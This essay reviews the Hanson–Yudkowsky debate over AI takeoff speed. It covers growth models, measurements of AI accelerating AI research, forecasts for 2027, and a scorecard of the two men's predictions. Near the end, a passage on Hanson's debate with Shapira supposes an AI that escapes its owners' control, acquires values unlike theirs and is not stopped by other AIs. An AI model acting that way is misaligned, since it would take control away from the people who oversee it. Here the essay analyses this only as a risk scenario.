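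### How many new assumptions are too many?

In *True Sources of Disagreement*, posted on 8 December, Yudkowsky asked which of the two models looked more "vetted by experience". He thought the other model was at best equal to his own on this test, and that his own might do better because it introduced fewer new quantities.

Hanson's equation for output had a long record, but his forecast also assumed that machines could replace any human worker and would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Nobody had tested either assumption. Without the machine workers, growth in his model goes back to 4.3%. Yudkowsky likewise started from a well-documented trend and added an untested claim about what drives it.

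A useful way to choose between the models is to change an assumption and see what happens. Counting assumptions is less useful, since a single untested one can produce the whole result. Hanson tried letting machines take over jobs gradually, and separating software from hardware, and growth still rose sharply. The infinite speed in Yudkowsky's model disappears if diminishing returns are as strong as the feedback. Hanson's checks make his model the better guide, at least to the minimum growth to expect.

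Hanson called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" and wrote that it left out what even the simplest growth models include. He also argued that the thousands of specialists in growth could tell which model was better vetted, though most readers couldn't. Yudkowsky wanted to know which parts of the models the specialists considered vetted and on what evidence. He wasn't sure he would trust their verdict on other kinds of minds, because their experience was entirely with humans.

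Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to find a judge. Yudkowsky suggested the economist James Miller, but Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who had seen Hanson's paper and liked it. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already discussed the issue, since he would not have offered someone as a neutral witness if he had influenced that person himself.

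Growth economists later took up the question. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* examines whether AI could cause "massive increases in growth rates, or even a singularity", and under what conditions. This lends some support to Hanson's trust in the field, but it came too late to help anyone choose between the two models in 2008.

### More workers or faster workers

Hanson's model combines the number of workers and their hours, training and speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable. Nine women can't have a baby in one month, and he thought ten thousand researchers couldn't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. He added that software managers had vetted this thoroughly.

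He also argued that faster chips must help at least as much as extra time would. Someone whose chips become a hundred times as fast can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or combine the two. They will pick whatever works best, so the gain must be at least as large as a hundredfold speedup of the research.

This works only if everything else the researchers need speeds up too. If they spend half their time waiting for experiments that take as long as before, thinking a hundred times as fast makes the whole project just under twice as fast. Yudkowsky assumed that robots and sensors would keep up, and said that if they were the bottleneck, the equation should follow their progress instead.

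Hanson accepted that a model could treat researchers' speed separately, and said he had written about communities of faster emulations. But he pointed out that companies such as Intel accept fewer working hours from some employees in return for lower pay or more experience, a trade-off that is missing from a model in which only speed matters.

Whether growth accelerates could depend on whether more computing power makes researchers faster or increases their number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diminishing returns are 0.7. If researchers become faster and the feedback is 1, φ is 0.3 and speed becomes infinite in about seven years. If there are more researchers instead, and a hundred times as many get only ten times as much done, the feedback is 0.5, φ is −0.2, and growth slows.

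### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

In 2013 Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report whose central question was the returns from reinvesting intelligence in greater intelligence. He looked for evidence in human evolution, chess programs and Moore's Law. This evidence was indirect because no AI was doing a significant share of AI research at the time, but researchers can now look directly for feedback from AI into AI research.

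One way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to time people working with and without it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such trials with software developers and reported that models from early 2025 slowed them down while newer ones sped them up (METR, 2026). But the trials became less reliable as the tools improved. In an update, METR (2026) said it was probably missing the developers who use AI most, mainly because developers had come to expect more from it. The second study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, and some participants chose tasks that suited AI.

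Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's own estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimate of the increase in the value of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and the median estimate of the increase in speed was 3 times. When the same question was used for each date, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

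Forecasters then have to extend such figures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how long the gain from AI, minus one, takes to double, and continued that trend until AI could fully automate coding. As an illustration, the same method can be applied to METR's survey, where the gain minus one rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, the total gain would be about 4.3 times by March 2027, well above the 2.5 that respondents predicted, and would reach tenfold around the start of 2028. At the rate respondents expected, it would reach tenfold in 2031.

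The broadest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the company's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

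Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models, because someone could still argue that the public models show a single jump followed by progress at the usual pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

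METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, didn't explain the acceleration. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Computing power also has a second use in AI research, which is running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more computing power for experiments as well. He used a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

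software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same compute, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. Tadepalli concluded that AI's share of the acceleration was below 50% once the extra compute was counted separately. That share depends partly on how the extra compute is counted, since the company may have bought it because AI made it more useful. But the distinction matters for future growth, because if AI labour grows in proportion to AI ability while research compute stays fixed, the feedback in the earlier equation is 0.55 instead of 1. Weaker diminishing returns would then be enough to stop growth from accelerating. The exponents come from a model, and Tadepalli doesn't treat the exact equation as essential to his conclusion.

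### From one lab to 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised much of its outlook within days using METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the speed of Anthropic's progress by 1.7. METR's main figures imply roughly the same multiplier, since attributing 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI adds about 0.7. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 and an AI share of one half, the multiplier would be only 1.2.

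The group used several methods to forecast when a company would rather use only AIs for its research than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Starting evidence | How the forecasters extend it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress in AI's research judgement | Linear trend | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' reports of how much AI helps them | Exponential trend | Mid-2028 |
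| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Recent trend | Late 2027 |
| Extra research speed for each point on a capability index | Linear rise in the gain per point | July or December 2027 |
| The 1.7-fold speedup | Simulated futures that match it | February 2027 (median) |

Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff. In the model, superintelligence is about a year away, but only if better software alone can keep accelerating progress. That condition requires φ to be positive in the earlier equation. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

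All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their dates are close together, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on data about the same company. The early part of each trend comes from observation or self-report. Everything after November 2026 depends on the trend continuing, or on a model of what happens as AI takes over more of the research.

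That model had just forecast badly. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for fully automated coding about three to five years later, largely because it expected smaller speedups before full automation. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and selected the simulated futures in which the speedup reached 1.7 times.

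Updating on a surprise is reasonable, but a single number can't determine the rest of the curve. When the group also required the simulations to match a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the forecast date moved later.

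## Have events since 2008 favoured Hanson or Yudkowsky?

Hanson's rule had little influence under its own name. When the forum LessWrong, which grew out of Overcoming Bias, reran old posts for new readers, MinibearRex (2012) summed up *Test Near, Apply Far* as advice to make sure that abstractions "pay their rent here, or at least nearby", and nobody commented. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) wrote that the conversation about AI risk had grown much larger but that he no longer seemed to be part of it.

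The question behind Hanson's rule is still relevant. Like Hanson and Yudkowsky, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had to choose between concepts that worked for earlier technologies and new ones made for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. This isn't evidence that they took the idea from Hanson.

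Hanson's longest attempt to apply standard theories to an unfamiliar future is *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world where emulations do most of the work. Its central argument, as he explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, is that emulations will take people's jobs once they are cheaper than people. Factories can make them as fast as anyone wants, so their numbers grow until wages fall close to subsistence. Human wages were near that level for most of history, so the theory had a long record on people before Hanson applied it to emulations. He relies on competition for the same reason, and on The Not Unreasonable Podcast he called it one of the most robust guides to strange worlds.

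The forecasts in *The Age of Em* can't yet be used to test the rule, because they apply only if emulations arrive. Hanson also proposed a three-year study of a future in which many AIs are built up through a relatively steady accumulation of software, a scenario closer to the world of 2026 than one with emulations.

### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a reviewer on LessWrong searched the posts, a live debate from 2011 and the two men's later summaries for predictions that events had since tested. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether the following 15 years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

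| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built store of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will emulations come before hand-coded AI? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI spread to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
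| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |
| Will AI take a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but thought a reader could reasonably judge the outcome to be anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The reviewer also thought Hanson's preference for abstractions with a record of successful prediction had held up well.

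The lead is fragile because the two questions about sharing are nearly the same, and counting them once gives Hanson and Yudkowsky two clear verdicts each. The reviewer also had to choose which passages counted as predictions, and many of the predictions were vague. One commenter compared such forecasts to astrology because people still disagreed after the events about who had been right. Another thought that Yudkowsky had made a few major mistakes but that his arguments were easier to repair than Hanson's.

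### Cyc and emulations

Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from an earlier program that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, so his team set out to enter facts into Cyc by hand until it had enough to learn for itself. Hanson admired Cyc's size and scope and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought most of that knowledge was an illusion. As a test, he suggested replacing every English name in a system with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc could do little more than count and check some simple logic.

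Modern language models learned far more than Cyc without using its database. Hanson had already softened his view by 2011, when he wrote that Cyc still didn't learn fast and that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

This forecast of Hanson's failed, but the failure is poor evidence against his rule. Lenat drew his lesson from his own experience with one program, and Cyc had not yet shown that a large store of facts would make an AI learn quickly. Someone who applied the rule strictly would have wanted to see that happen before expecting much from the approach.

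AI has advanced enormously since 2008, while a working copy of a human brain still looks distant. This tests only the two men's forecasts, and it tests them weakly. Hanson thought emulations just slightly more likely to come first, so he must have given hand-coded AI almost a 50% chance. Even a forecaster who was certain that AI would come first would have given it only about twice the probability Hanson did. Today's systems also differ from what either man had in mind, since programmers write the training method and the system learns most of its abilities from data.

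### Shared designs and bigger computers

Hanson's forecast about sharing is a much better test of the rule, because he based it on the history of other technologies. He argued that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms, then converge as people learn what works and standards take hold. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. He expected AI designs to converge too, which would make it easier for one project to use another's work.

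Yudkowsky thought the AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that he could hardly imagine them exchanging anything. He expected even two AIs with the same design to form their own concepts, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language".

AI designs did converge. By 2023 most leading systems used neural networks, and a large share of those used one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, text and images. This was a success for an abstraction that had already worked elsewhere.

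Hanson was right about designs, but the evidence on whether AIs can share what they have learned is mixed. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging the numbers that store what they learned. But commenters on the 2023 review pointed out that averaging generally works only if the networks share their early training. Some of them would have given this point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch, which is surprising if learned content is easy to reuse. Others replied that developers often train one model on another's output, which passes on knowledge, though in a way closer to teaching than to copying.

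Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. He expected better algorithms to matter much more than bigger machines. Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fits Hanson's description well. Its creators ran a neural network on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in major training runs doubled about every six months, or about 16 times, for a total increase of about 65,000-fold.

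Yudkowsky's defenders argue that algorithms were still scarcer than computing power. If someone had sent the main deep learning papers back to 2008, researchers might have made rapid progress with the computers they had. Yudkowsky himself later blamed the need for huge computers on the limits of human researchers. He could be right that a much better algorithm exists, since nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop can't run a human-level mind. But forecasters have to predict what researchers will actually find, and anyone who relied on his view would have badly underestimated the demand for chips.

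This comparison also supports the rule. Hanson drew on what older AI researchers had repeatedly seen in their own field, while Yudkowsky drew partly on a single comparison of human and chimpanzee brains.

### Neural networks and AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky was dismissive of neural networks in 2008. In his post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he criticized the hope that they would produce intelligence without their builders understanding how. Developers have since done much of what he thought unpromising.

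In his 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that systems such as GPT-3, an early large language model, were simpler and generalized more widely than his earlier arguments had suggested. He presented this mistake as favouring his side of the debate, because he remembered Hanson expecting AI to need separate training for many narrow subjects. The 2023 reviewer searched the debate for the argument Yudkowsky described and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky had said that an AI able to replace a human researcher could also learn many other jobs, but that claim is about breadth of ability, which a complicated system could also have.

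Neither man forecast events since 2008 well. Little in Hanson's account would have led anyone to expect one simple design to write essays, translate and program. Yudkowsky did expect one system to have such a broad range of abilities, but he had the wrong kind of system in mind. We can infer little about Hanson's rule from these failures.

In 2017, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used no human games, yet within days it played better than people who could draw on centuries of accumulated skill. Yudkowsky thought this defeated the idea that the need for human knowledge would hold back a rapid rise in AI's abilities. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much human knowledge.

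Hanson's reply is reasonable for Go, which has fixed rules and a clear result after every game. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see the whole map, began by learning from human games. Language models depend far more on human knowledge, since developers train them on a large share of what people have written.

The evidence since then has weakened both positions. The most general AI systems did need human writing, as Hanson expected. But the proofs that models found in 2026 show that learning from people doesn't confine a model to what people already know. An AI may absorb human knowledge early and then go beyond it, which would fit Yudkowsky's account better than Hanson's.

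### Forecasts made in advance

Scoring old arguments leaves too much room for interpretation, so it is better to have forecasters state their odds beforehand. Yudkowsky tried this in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to transform the economy gradually before it became overwhelmingly powerful. They had trouble finding events in the next few years on which they clearly disagreed. Yudkowsky's theory was mostly about what would happen as AI neared overwhelming power, and he didn't think it ruled out smooth progress until then.

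Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about how likely an AI was to perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

The result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by at least two to one. If this is the only evidence, someone who had trusted their ways of forecasting equally should now trust Yudkowsky's about twice as much. But both thought the event unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky's 16% by about three to one. The bet also concerned how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so it is weak evidence about whether a single AI will overtake the world.

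*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that the medal fitted an existing trend in the length of tasks AI systems could complete. If so, Christiano's expectation of steady progress may have been sound even though his number was too low. But METR had not published that trend in 2021, and the right trend is easier to pick once the result is known. A commenter on the post tried to extend the method to a test of general computer use and admitted there was little data outside machine learning and mathematics.

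A larger group did no better on the Olympiad. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, made up of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. When the institute later scored the short-term questions, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

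This is discouraging for anyone hoping to settle the dispute by asking whoever has the best record. It is only a partial test of Hanson's rule, which is about abstractions rather than people. A superforecaster may do well by following the news closely and avoiding overconfidence, without any theory that would apply to machine minds. The participants were also unusually able, so luck may explain much of the difference in their scores.

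AI forecasters now allow a more direct test of Hanson's rule. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He thinks the next task is to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question, such as conditional questions about how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This approach is very close to Hanson's advice to companies about prediction markets, and researchers could use it to measure how well success on near questions carries over to far ones.

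### Has growth stayed local?

Where Yudkowsky expected foom in a single AI, Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

The public ranking of models looks more like Hanson's picture. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October 2026 on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Google released Gemini 4 Neon three weeks later, and the firm ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No company has kept the others far behind for long. Abilities also spread between different kinds of developer. Alexander reports that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind startups' specialized systems at forecasting.

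Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Public rankings can therefore hide a large lead, and the newest abilities may stay inside a company for some time. But the report doesn't show that one company is far ahead of the others, since two rivals both appear to have such models. So far, growth has been more concentrated than Hanson's talk of a whole economy suggests, but much less concentrated than it would be with Yudkowsky's single AI.

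Small leads could still become decisive if progress speeds up. If AI ability doubles every year, a company that is six months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. The leading companies are close today, which is good evidence about the last few years but weaker evidence about a period of much faster growth. Hanson's forecast has done better so far, but Yudkowsky's main forecast has not yet been tested.

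### Hanson's later views

Hanson has changed his mind less than events might have led people to expect. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group, he said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and the money and time had other uses. In 2023 he summarized his position again, writing that if past trends continued, the world economy would probably enter a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes this summary and argues against it.

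In 2024 Hanson debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity. Hanson said the most relevant measure of AI progress was the share of jobs AI could do more cheaply than people. He thought it quite possible that people would still be better at some jobs in 2100.

Shapira asked, much as Yudkowsky had in 2008, how this approach would have predicted the rise of humans. Hanson answered more fully this time, saying that an observer could have noticed that early humans were unusually good at copying useful behaviour from each other, and could have expected this ability to improve itself. He granted that the sudden steps in growth would have been harder to foresee. But the observer would first have had to know to watch copying. Hanson also said that he used brain size to extend his growth series back before humans because it was the best measure he could find. Both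 choices are much easier to make with hindsight, so his answer doesn't show that tested abstractions would have worked.

Hanson argued that a single AI would cause a disaster only if many things went wrong. A weak system must improve enormously, across many subjects, without anyone stopping it. It must have goals and act on them, escape its owners' control and end up with values unlike theirs. Other AIs must also fail to stop it. If each of these seven conditions has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all seven is 0.8%.

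Shapira objected that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to name a common cause that makes the parts happen together. A very large jump in ability is an obvious candidate, since it would make an AI harder to monitor, control and oppose. If the jump has a 50% chance and each of the other six conditions then has a 90% chance, the chance of all seven is about 27%. The two men disagree mostly about whether such a jump is possible within one system, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that.

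They also disagreed about how much warning people would get. Hanson said he would look for AI taking over work at a faster rate, and for a matching rise in the income of the companies that supply it. He thought such a change would take about five years, long enough for people to notice. Shapira compared waiting for such a sign to tigers waiting for the Industrial Revolution before worrying about humans.

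The income of AI companies has risen. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at a rate of $30.5 billion a year in December 2025. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year, according to The Wall Street Journal. That is still only about 0.05% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, so the industry's very rapid growth would barely show in figures for the whole economy. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, Hanson's measure may give much less than five years' warning.
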